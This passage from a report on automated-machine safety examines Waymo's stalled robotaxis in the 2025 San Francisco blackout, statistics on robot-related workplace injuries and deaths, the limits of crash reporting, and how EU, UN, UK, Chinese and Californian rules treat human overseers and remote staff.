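This calculation overstates the queue, because it ends with more waiting requests than cars. If a waiting car sends no further requests, the queue stops growing with 800 cars still moving freely, since those cars send the 4,800 requests an hour that staff can answer. Of the other 200 cars, 40 are getting an answer and 160 are waiting, for about two minutes each. But if each moving car sends a request every two minutes, as it might when every second intersection is confusing, only 160 cars are moving freely and 800 are waiting, for 10 minutes each.

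More staff would help, but hiring enough for the worst day is expensive. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. It assumes one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per answer. In an emergency, 147,000 vehicles might need help at the same moment. Even if all 19,072 operators were on duty, the last of these vehicles would wait more than half an hour. (The request rate comes from Waymo's test drives in 2018, so the staffing figure is only a rough guide to current fleets.)

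### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day, reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

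However, the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer held up traffic on streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

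Over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's report on a city hearing in March (SFCTA, 2026). Waymo's own account does not give a number. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

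The two accounts are compatible, because a car can cross several dark signals and then get stuck at the next, but they give very different impressions of the day. The success rate per intersection is a poor measure of harm, because a single stuck car can block an ambulance.

Staffing alone probably does not explain the delays. Seventy people, the number on duty in February, could have answered one request from each of 1,500 cars in about 11 minutes if each answer had taken 30 seconds. More likely, cars that had passed one dark signal soon asked again at the next, and cars stuck in a jam needed more than a simple confirmation. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, who needed cars moved. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for a response.

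Many of these cars may not have been in a minimal risk condition as ISO defines it. The standard classifies a temporary stop as part of normal driving if the ADS can still drive, as it can when a car pauses for a confirmation. Rules that apply only to minimal risk maneuvers might therefore not cover this kind of blockage.

### Fixes and a later case

Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively and ask for help less often. It also said at the hearing that it had adjusted its driving system, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Researchers are working on similar ranking methods. *FleetAgent* (2026), for example, uses compact messages from vehicles to identify those most likely to need an operator.

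Having cars ask remote staff for confirmation less often is a better response to an outage than trying to answer their requests faster. However, it removes a human check, so some cars may enter an intersection that an operator would have told them to avoid. Given more than 7,000 successful crossings, that risk looks smaller than the risk from hundreds of blocked lanes, but Waymo has not published how often a confirmation request prevented a mistake.

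The remedy also addresses only dark traffic lights. An earthquake or a flood could produce a surge of different questions, and might disable the mobile network too. A more general safeguard would be to give every request a time limit. If no answer arrived in time, the car would take a cautious default action, such as turning away from the blocked street or parking. Parking may not always be possible, since Kröger and Brettin note that a shoulder may not have room for several vehicles.

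City officials could not determine how well prepared Waymo is for the next surge. At the hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although the company had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier. They also declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

The shooting in Austin happened at about the same time as the hearing. A single Waymo car blocked an ambulance there, even without a surge. A shorter queue would help in such a case only if someone recognized within seconds that this car had to move first. In San Francisco, first responders had moved at least two cars themselves during the blackout, and Waymo agreed with the city that it relies on them too much to move its cars.

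## What injury and crash records show

Most of the driverless cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout won't appear in crash statistics because they didn't hit anything. Factory records similarly cover injuries but not cases where a robot stopped just in time. They do show fairly clearly that most deaths involving robots happen while someone is dealing with a fault or servicing the machine, rather than during normal operation.

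### Deaths and injuries at work

The US census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the census's short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, about three quarters of them in manufacturing. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person.

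Layne believes 41 is an undercount because a keyword search misses descriptions that use other words, such as "manipulator". His employer, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), had earlier counted 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). The two counts probably use different definitions of a robot. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant cases. Of the 20 most recent entries for "robot" in a May 2025 copy of OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, nine are marked as fatal, and one of those deaths was from natural causes.

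Layne counted seven to nine deaths in each period of five or six years. Over roughly the same time, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, although a firm answer would require the number of robots in use in the United States.

The best US source on severe injuries is the reports employers must send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) when a worker loses an eye, has an amputation or is admitted to hospital. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. The researchers conclude that guards and collision avoidance need to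 detect individual extremities. A scanner at shin height, for example, doesn't detect a hand.

These reports contain only what the employer chose to write. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains that they come from just 32 of 54 states and territories, because the others run their own safety programs. Michigan is one of the states left out, although it had six of the deaths in Layne's study, as many as any other state. Robots account for a tiny share of the reports. AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026) gives a total of 9,034 reports for 2024, while the robot accidents averaged about 10 a year.

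The largest collection covers milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved at most a week off work. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Contact with an object or machine caused 58 percent of the claims. Another 21 percent came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, and 11 percent from slips, trips and falls. A safety function that stops the arm would not have prevented the overexertion injuries or the falls.

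| Dataset | Stationary robots | Mobile robots | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Severe accidents reported to OSHA, 2015–2022 | 54 | 23 | 0 |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 937 | 64 | 75 |

Suresh and colleagues classify 76 percent of the Ohio claims as collaborative, a label that covers applications such as welding and material handling in which a person worked with the robot. It doesn't mean that force-limited arms caused the injuries, and many of the claims date from before such arms were common.

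Yearly claims fell by 51 percent over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. That is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee counts. Ohio also lost many manufacturing jobs in those years, and the data end in the first year of the pandemic. The state's insurance fund also leaves out most very large employers, which are the ones most likely to have many robots.

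South Korea has more robots per factory worker than any other country. According to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, industrial robots there killed or injured 355 people from 2011 to 2020, including 29 who died. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. The repeated figure of 355 suggests that someone confused a total with a subtotal, but both sources imply roughly 35 cases a year.

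These counts don't show whether robots make factories more dangerous overall. A robot that takes over heavy lifting may prevent many back injuries and cause one crushed hand. Asia Business Daily's *As Industrial Robot Adoption Increases... Industrial Accidents Decrease, Health Conditions Improve* reports that a Bank of Korea study found fewer industrial accidents as robot use grew, though risk remained during installation, repair and inspection.

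### Maintenance, jams and restarts

At least 24 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study (59 percent) happened during maintenance. The type of maintenance is known for 17 of these, and in 12 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Small interruptions therefore seem more dangerous than planned overhauls, perhaps because people are less likely to shut everything down for a short job. Maintenance was recorded in 42 percent of the deaths before 2005 and 73 percent of those after, but the accident descriptions also became more detailed, so the real share may not have risen.

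Exposure explains part of this pattern. Nobody should be near a fenced robot while it runs normally, and the people who do go inside the fence are mostly there to fix something. If maintenance makes up 5 percent of the hours that people spend within a robot's reach, the risk of death per hour is about 27 times as high during maintenance as at other times, but if it makes up 30 percent, the risk is only about three times as high. Nobody has recorded the hours, so it is unknown which figure is closer.

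OSHA's technical manual cites Swedish and Japanese research in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair rather than normal operation. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) grouped 303 accident reports by circumstance, and "unexpected activation" accounted for more than 60 percent. Sensor and signal errors were more common in the later reports than in the earlier ones.

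The evidence for milder injuries is much weaker. The Ohio study did not record whether anyone was doing maintenance. The robot had no power in 28 percent of the claims where its state was known, so an unexpected restart can't explain those injuries. The pattern could also change as more robots operate without cages, because people will spend more time near robots that are running normally.

A robot that has stopped can still kill someone when it restarts. In June 2016, an assembly line halted at the Ajin USA car-parts plant in Alabama, and Regina Elsea, aged 20, entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her, according to Claims Journal (2016). OSHA found that the company had no procedures to prevent machinery from starting up during maintenance. Ajin pleaded guilty in a criminal case in 2020, and a court ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution,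 according to The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023).

SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a post on a safety website, describes the death of an 18-year-old who walked into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor in December 2024. The entrance sensors stopped the robot as they should, but a coworker who didn't know he was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. The interlock required a deliberate reset before the robot could restart, but the coworker either couldn't see him or didn't check. A personal padlock on the controls would have prevented the restart.

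Mobile robots can fail in the same way. In one fatality investigation that Layne describes, a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

### Three deaths and the safeguards that failed

Robert Williams was the first person known to have died in a robot accident in the United States. In January 1979, he climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to collect parts by hand. A machine that also retrieved parts there hit him from behind. Layne, who describes the case without naming him, reports that the machine kept working and that 30 minutes passed before anyone found him. The necessary safeguard, one that would detect a person in the rack and stop the machine, was missing. In 1983, a jury awarded his family $10 million in damages from the machine's manufacturer.

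Kenji Urada died in July 1981 while working on a faulty robot at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. According to press accounts, he climbed over the safety fence instead of opening its gate, which would have cut the robot's power, and he did not switch the robot off completely. The robot's arm then pushed him into another machine. The gate switch could not detect a person who entered by another route.

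The third death happened in November 2023 at a vegetable-packing plant in South Gyeongsang Province, South Korea. A man in his forties, who worked for a robotics company, was checking the sensor of a robot that stacked boxes of peppers on pallets. Asia Business Daily reports that the robot misidentified him as a box, lifted him with its gripper and crushed him. The police were still investigating, so this explanation may be incomplete. But a sensor that finds boxes for the gripper cannot be relied on to protect people, so a separate safety function should have kept the arm still while he was within its reach, however the software classified him.

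Training alone would probably not have prevented these deaths. Urada was a maintenance worker, and the man in South Korea worked for a robotics company. A die-cast operator in the United States also died in July 1984, pinned between a robot and a steel post. He had 15 years of die-casting experience and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier, according to NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984).

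### Why workers defeat safeguards

Workers usually bypass a safeguard because it gets in the way of work they are supposed to finish. Suppose a dirty sensor stops a cell 10 times per shift. Wiping it takes one minute, or 10 if the worker also shuts the cell down properly, locks the controls and restarts. Following the procedure every time loses an extra 90 minutes of production per shift. A worker who skips it gets the line moving sooner and is almost always unhurt, which makes the next shortcut seem safer than it is.

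OSHA's technical manual lists time pressure from employers, and sometimes from workers themselves, as a source of robot hazards. It lists familiarity as the most common problem among human errors, because people who know a robot well tend to put themselves in dangerous positions. Some faults are visible only while the machine is running. If the designer has not provided a safe way to watch it up close, a technician has a practical reason to override the safeguard that stops it.

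Managers are often involved in bypassing safeguards as well. After a supervisor died servicing a molding machine in Decatur, Alabama, in July 2024, federal investigators found that the employer, Haier US Appliance Solutions, had allowed workers to bypass the machine's safety doors. An OSHA official quoted by the U.S. Department of Labor (2025) accused the company of putting production schedules and profit ahead of safety. The machine was not a robot, but robot cells have similar doors and operate under similar production schedules.

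Discipline alone is therefore a weak remedy. It is better to remove the reason for going inside the fence, for example by moving the sensor to where a worker can clean it from outside, or by fixing whatever keeps making it dirty. Cutting false stops from 10 per shift to one would reduce the time saved by shortcuts from 90 minutes to nine.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

For vehicles, the main US source of crash data is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

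NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Minor crashes of vehicles with an ADS need a report only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A crash of a Level 2 car no longer needs a report merely because a vehicle was towed away. Because fewer crashes now need a report, a fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer cars.

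Crash rates can't be calculated from reports under the order, because companies don't have to report how many miles they drive with the system on. A manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also learn of many more crashes than one that depends on customer complaints, so it will seem to have a worse record. Several companies may report the same crash. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold its description of what happened as confidential.

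### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies that test automated vehicles to report their disengagements each year. These are occasions when the system failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. The reports also include the miles driven, so journalists and companies have often ranked the cars by miles per disengagement.

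Ranking companies by how often their test drivers take over is close to worthless. Each company decides which takeovers were necessary for safety. A car driving in empty suburbs will have fewer takeovers than one driving in central San Francisco, and a cautious test driver will take over more often than a careless one. The ranking could even be harmful, since a test driver who hesitates to intervene improves the company's figure. The reports also leave out Level 2 cars and the miles that driverless cars cover in commercial service.

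In 2025, the department proposed rules that would replace disengagement reports with reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. Counting immobilized vehicles would be a clear improvement because it would record events like the San Francisco blackout.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The strongest evidence about driverless cars comes from comparisons of crash rates. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles with no one behind the wheel with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities. The Waymo crash data came mostly from Standing General Order reports, and the human crash data came from police records. The researchers excluded freeways from the benchmarks and adjusted the benchmarks for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

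Compared with the benchmark, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. Even the lower end would be a large improvement. The researchers worked for Waymo, but NHTSA publishes much of the crash data, so anyone can check it.

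The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would average about 0.7 over the study's 56.7 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance could still be as dangerous as human drivers. The results also apply only to one company's cars in the places where it chose to operate, and they provide no evidence about Level 2 cars or about a driver's ability to take over.

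### Why these records don't measure handoffs

Suppose a test fleet of Level 3 cars issues 1,000 takeover requests. In 990 cases, the driver takes over smoothly. In nine, the driver brakes or swerves dangerously but hits nothing, and in one the car crashes. The Standing General Order would produce at most one report. A disengagement report might list many of the 1,000 takeovers, but it would not have to record how well each one went. A crash rate would include the crash without showing that a handoff caused it. The nine near misses would be the most useful evidence of whether the requests came early enough, but none of the three records would identify them.

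The 30-second rule creates another ambiguity because it covers both a crash half a second after the driver takes over and a crash 25 seconds after. In the second case, the driver may have had plenty of time to understand the traffic and made a mistake. Investigators can tell the two cases apart using the car's own data, as they did after the death in Tempe, but they do this for only a few crashes.

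For robotaxis, crash rates measure the car and its remote staff together. A car could depend heavily on the staff and still have a low crash rate if they regularly corrected its mistakes. A car that stops whenever it is unsure would also have a low crash rate, but it might block an ambulance.

### The missing denominators

Four kinds of numbers would make these records much more useful. The first is the hours people spend within a machine's reach. If two factories each report one injury, but people spent 1,000 hours near the robots in one and 100,000 in the other, the injury rates differ by a factor of 100, which injury counts alone don't show. Robot cells that use speed and separation monitoring (SSM) already measure how close people are, so they could record these hours with little extra effort.

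It would also help to know how often machines request human help and how long they wait for a response. Robotaxi operators have these figures but keep them private. For cars with a driver, the useful figure would be the share of takeover requests that end in a controlled response, broken down by road type and by how much time the driver had.

False stops are harder to count. A safety controller can record every protective stop, but somebody has to review a sample to find out whether a person was in danger. The review is worth doing because a factory could use the results to find the cells where workers are most likely to bypass the safeguard.

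Near misses are the hardest events to collect, because people have to admit that something almost went wrong, but they are also the quickest way to find out whether a change works. Suppose a company averages one death every 50 years and one near miss a month, such as a reset while someone is still inside the robot's cell. If a new procedure halved the near misses, two years of records before the change and two years after would probably be enough to detect the improvement, as long as people reported just as diligently throughout. Detecting a halving in deaths would take more than 1,000 years of records on each side.

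## What the law requires

Companies rarely publish near misses or waiting times unless a law requires it. The technical limits for robots are mostly voluntary too, because ISO can't force a factory to follow its standards. Legislators tend to set a broad duty, such as protecting people from moving parts, and leave the numbers to standards committees. How legally binding those numbers are depends on the country.

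### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

In the EU, a robot must meet the health and safety requirements in the law before its manufacturer can put the CE marking on it and sell it. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, the technical details come mainly from European harmonized standards. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the robot meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. A manufacturer may use another method, but it must then prove that the result complies.

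The presumption of conformity covers only what is within the harmonized standard's scope. The maker of a humanoid can't yet rely on it for the risk of falling, because ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. Where no harmonized standard exists, manufacturers still have to assess the risks using current technical standards. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that they should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

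The United States has no comparable requirement before sale. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the US adoption of ISO 10218, is voluntary and gains legal force partly through contracts. If a car maker requires it in a purchase order, a supplier that delivers a robot cell without a restart interlock is in breach of contract, even if no one is hurt.

OSHA can also use the standard as evidence against an employer. It has no rule specific to robots, but the "general duty" clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce the clause, OSHA must prove, among other things, that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. A published standard that describes the hazard and a remedy is good evidence of both points.

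This clause binds only the employer, not the company that built the robot. Violating it also cannot support the federal criminal charge for willfully causing a worker's death, which requires breaking a specific OSHA rule. Prosecutors could charge Ajin after Regina Elsea's death because OSHA has a specific rule on isolating machinery from its power during maintenance. An employer that ignored only the separation distances in R15.06 could not face the same charge.

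### Learned safety functions under the Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027. It is the first EU machinery law with rules for "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", its term for machine learning that affects what a machine does.

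The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If the machine has self-evolving behavior and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. This data could help investigators find out why a detector missed a crouching worker.

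Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Another is complete machines with such a system built in, though the outside body assesses only that system.

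A learned policy therefore doesn't need outside assessment on this ground if it only moves the arm and a conventional safety controller supervises it. That gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep learned components out of the safety channel, which is also the better engineering choice for now.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Most person detectors learn during development and stay fixed after sale, so a manufacturer could argue that they no longer evolve and need no outside assessment. A broader reading that includes fixed networks makes more sense, because gaps in the training data are just as dangerous in a network that has stopped learning.

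A factory can also take on the manufacturer's duties by making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Loading a learned policy onto an old arm could qualify if the fence and scanner no longer suit its movements.

### A supervisor for mobile machinery

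Where supervision is relevant, the Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor, to send information and alerts to the person overseeing it. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the association of European farm-machinery makers, explains that this supervisor can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

The legal text allows the supervisor to give these commands only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are working. The information must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of dangerous situations that require the supervisor to act. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is off.

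However, the regulation defines supervision as non-permanent monitoring and doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or how long they may take to respond. A truck moving at 2 meters per second travels 20 meters while its supervisor spends 10 seconds finishing with another machine and reading the alert. The supervisor can't reliably prevent a collision, and the regulation doesn't depend on them to do so. It separately requires either a closed-off working area or sensors that detect people and obstacles.

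### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. A stop button that makes a walking robot fall on someone would not meet the last condition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the act with the latest changes marked.

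Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles belong together, because a stop button is of little use to someone who isn't allowed to press it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since July 27, 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the AI Act's annex that already contained the EU's approval rules for cars. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly there, and Article 14, on human oversight, is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

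The requirements to be carried over include Article 14, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 26. A robot's manufacturer will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the factory using the robot will have no duty under the AI Act to give the overseer authority and support. Employers' general duties under EU workplace law to train staff and provide safe equipment will only partly make up for this.

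*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. They may also rely on standards written for that act until equivalent standards exist for machinery.

The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behavior apply from January 2027, but the requirements derived from Article 14 may not apply until August 2028, about 18 months later. The new date for high-risk AI that the AI Act regulates directly, in areas such as recruitment, is December 2, 2027.

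The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". According to its recitals, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance. The provider's description of a product therefore matters a great deal. A company might describe its person detector as a way to avoid unnecessary stops, and an authority would then have to show that the detector protects people in practice.

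### The UN regulation and the British act

The UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for a regulation on automated driving systems (ADS) that covers much more than the lane-keeping systems of Regulation 157. An ADS will have to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026), which expected the regulation to enter into force within about a month. Under the legal notice from the United Nations (2026), however, countries have six months from July 30, 2026 to object to the draft, numbered Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

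According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring in service. This suits a technology for which nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. But an authority must then judge the safety argument for a remote control center without a fixed response time to check it against.

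The UN text is particularly vague about remote staff. It refers to "remote" activities 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination, according to a proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The working group has listed remote assistance as a subject for later versions. Two countries could therefore apply the same regulation but differ widely on what a remote assistant must be able to do.

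Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines the human roles more clearly. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. A car that needs a supervising driver fails this test, and it is an offense to market it in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. Tesla's statements about whiteouts would be hard to defend under such a rule.

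The act makes a company responsible for how each authorized car drives. A car that may need a person to take over has a "user-in-charge". The car must give that person a takeover request they can perceive and enough time to respond, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope if they never respond. For cars without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The act leaves details such as staffing and response times to later regulations. The government has been aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

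### California's deadlines for remote staff

California now has the most concrete rules on how quickly robotaxi companies must respond to emergency services. The California DMV announced them on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*), and the emergency provisions took effect on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close an area, companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave it. Emergency workers must also have access to a manual override so they can move a car themselves.

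A 30-second limit is, on paper, a large improvement over the long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, but it applies only to answering the call, not to moving the car. The two-minute limit likewise covers only the instruction to the fleet, and a car stuck at a dark intersection may be unable to follow it. The manual override is more dependable when remote staff are overloaded, although it gives firefighters a job that the city has complained about.

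The rules also introduce licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. The DMV's announcement mentions no limit on where they may work or how many vehicles each may handle. The standards apply only to cars at Level 3 and above, so they don't cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving as long as it remains a Level 2 system.

Companies now report immobilized vehicles instead of disengagements, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The reports include how many minutes each vehicle stood in the road and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. A car counts as immobilized only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely, so a car that waits 20 minutes for advice and then drives on by itself doesn't count. In the blackout, only about 4 percent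 of the stalled cars are known to have been retrieved, so the new reports could miss most of the stalled cars in a similar event. The Assembly's paper leaves out even those retrievals and says that the Waymo cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot.

Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Phil Koopman, a robotaxi critic, says in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company and that the consequences matter more. In 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, so it negotiated with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a narrower operational design domain (ODD).

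### Federal guidance and Chinese staffing limits

US federal action in 2026 has mostly been consultation. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for opinions on a global technical regulation, a parallel UN text for countries such as the United States that don't take part in the UN approval system. The regulation creates no duty for American manufacturers unless the government adopts it through a domestic process. NHTSA is also seeking to renew its crash-reporting order in reduced form.

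GlobalAutoRegs reports that on July 31 the agency began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may add a chapter on emergency responders. Comments are open until July 31, 2027. Until the government adopts binding rules, its main power over an unsafe handoff is to order a recall, which requires showing that a defect poses an unreasonable risk. It may try to do this in the Tesla visibility case.

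China combines its new mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars with pilot permits and local rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global text and add more detailed provisions.

China's transport ministry guidelines from December 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety staff only if each person looks after no more than three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70, but its staff have a different job, so this doesn't show that it is understaffed. The ratio doesn't guarantee a prompt response, because two cars have to wait if all three need help at once, but an inspector can check it by counting people and cars.

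### Who is liable after a handoff

Suppose a Level 3 car signals its driver to take over, she does so six seconds later, and one second after that she hits a motorcycle she hadn't noticed. In Britain, the driver, legally called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but this immunity ends when she takes control or when the time allowed for taking over runs out. She could therefore be charged for her driving in that last second, although a court could consider how little time she had. Compensating the motorcyclist is simpler, because one insurer covers the car whether it is driving itself or she is driving, and can later try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

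The UN regulations govern the approval of vehicles and leave liability to national law. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive will help people injured by products sold after December 9, 2026, because it treats software as a product and doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was careless. The motorcyclist would still have to prove that the takeover request was defective, for instance because it came too late.

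Under Shenzhen's 2022 rules, when an automated car is at fault in a crash, the driver is liable to the victim, or the owner or manager if the car has no driver. Whoever pays can then seek compensation from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. This gives the victim an obvious person to sue, but a driver who received a useless warning has to pay first and prove the defect afterwards.

American courts decide such cases mainly under state law, and the results vary. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. In 2025, a federal jury in Florida assigned two thirds of the fault for a fatal crash to a driver who had reached for his dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot, and one third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million,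 mostly in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. A driver's duty to supervise doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer from liability, but the driver is often the one convicted of a crime.

### Does the overseer have time, information and authority?

A law can require a human overseer without ensuring that the overseer can do anything useful. The table compares what some of the texts specify.

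| Text and person | Time to act | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, supervisor | Not specified | A complete view of the machine, and alerts | Stop, restart or move to a safe position |
| AI Act, overseer | Not specified | The system's limits, and help in interpreting its output | Override or stop; the deployer must assign authority |
| UN Regulation 157, driver | Normally at least 10 seconds | A request that escalates | Take control |
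| UK act, user-in-charge | Long enough to take over | A request the person can perceive | Take control |
| California, remote staff | 30 seconds to answer emergency services | The vehicle's location and status | Immobilize the vehicle |

Time is the most neglected of the three. Only Regulation 157 and California's rules give a number of seconds, and California's limit doesn't apply when a car requests advice. The British wording is in principle stricter than a fixed number, because some drivers need longer than 10 seconds. But it protects people only if the authority requires evidence from realistic tests before accepting a manufacturer's figure.

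Production pressure can also keep supervisors from using the authority they have on paper. The supervisor of a warehouse fleet may have a stop button that meets every requirement of the Machinery Regulation, but her manager may complain each time she uses it. Article 26 of the AI Act addresses this problem most directly, but the Omnibus did not carry it over to machinery.

Written procedures won't show whether an overseer can cope, so an inspector could learn more by triggering an unannounced alert during a night shift, timing the response, and asking the person on duty what they believed they were allowed to do.
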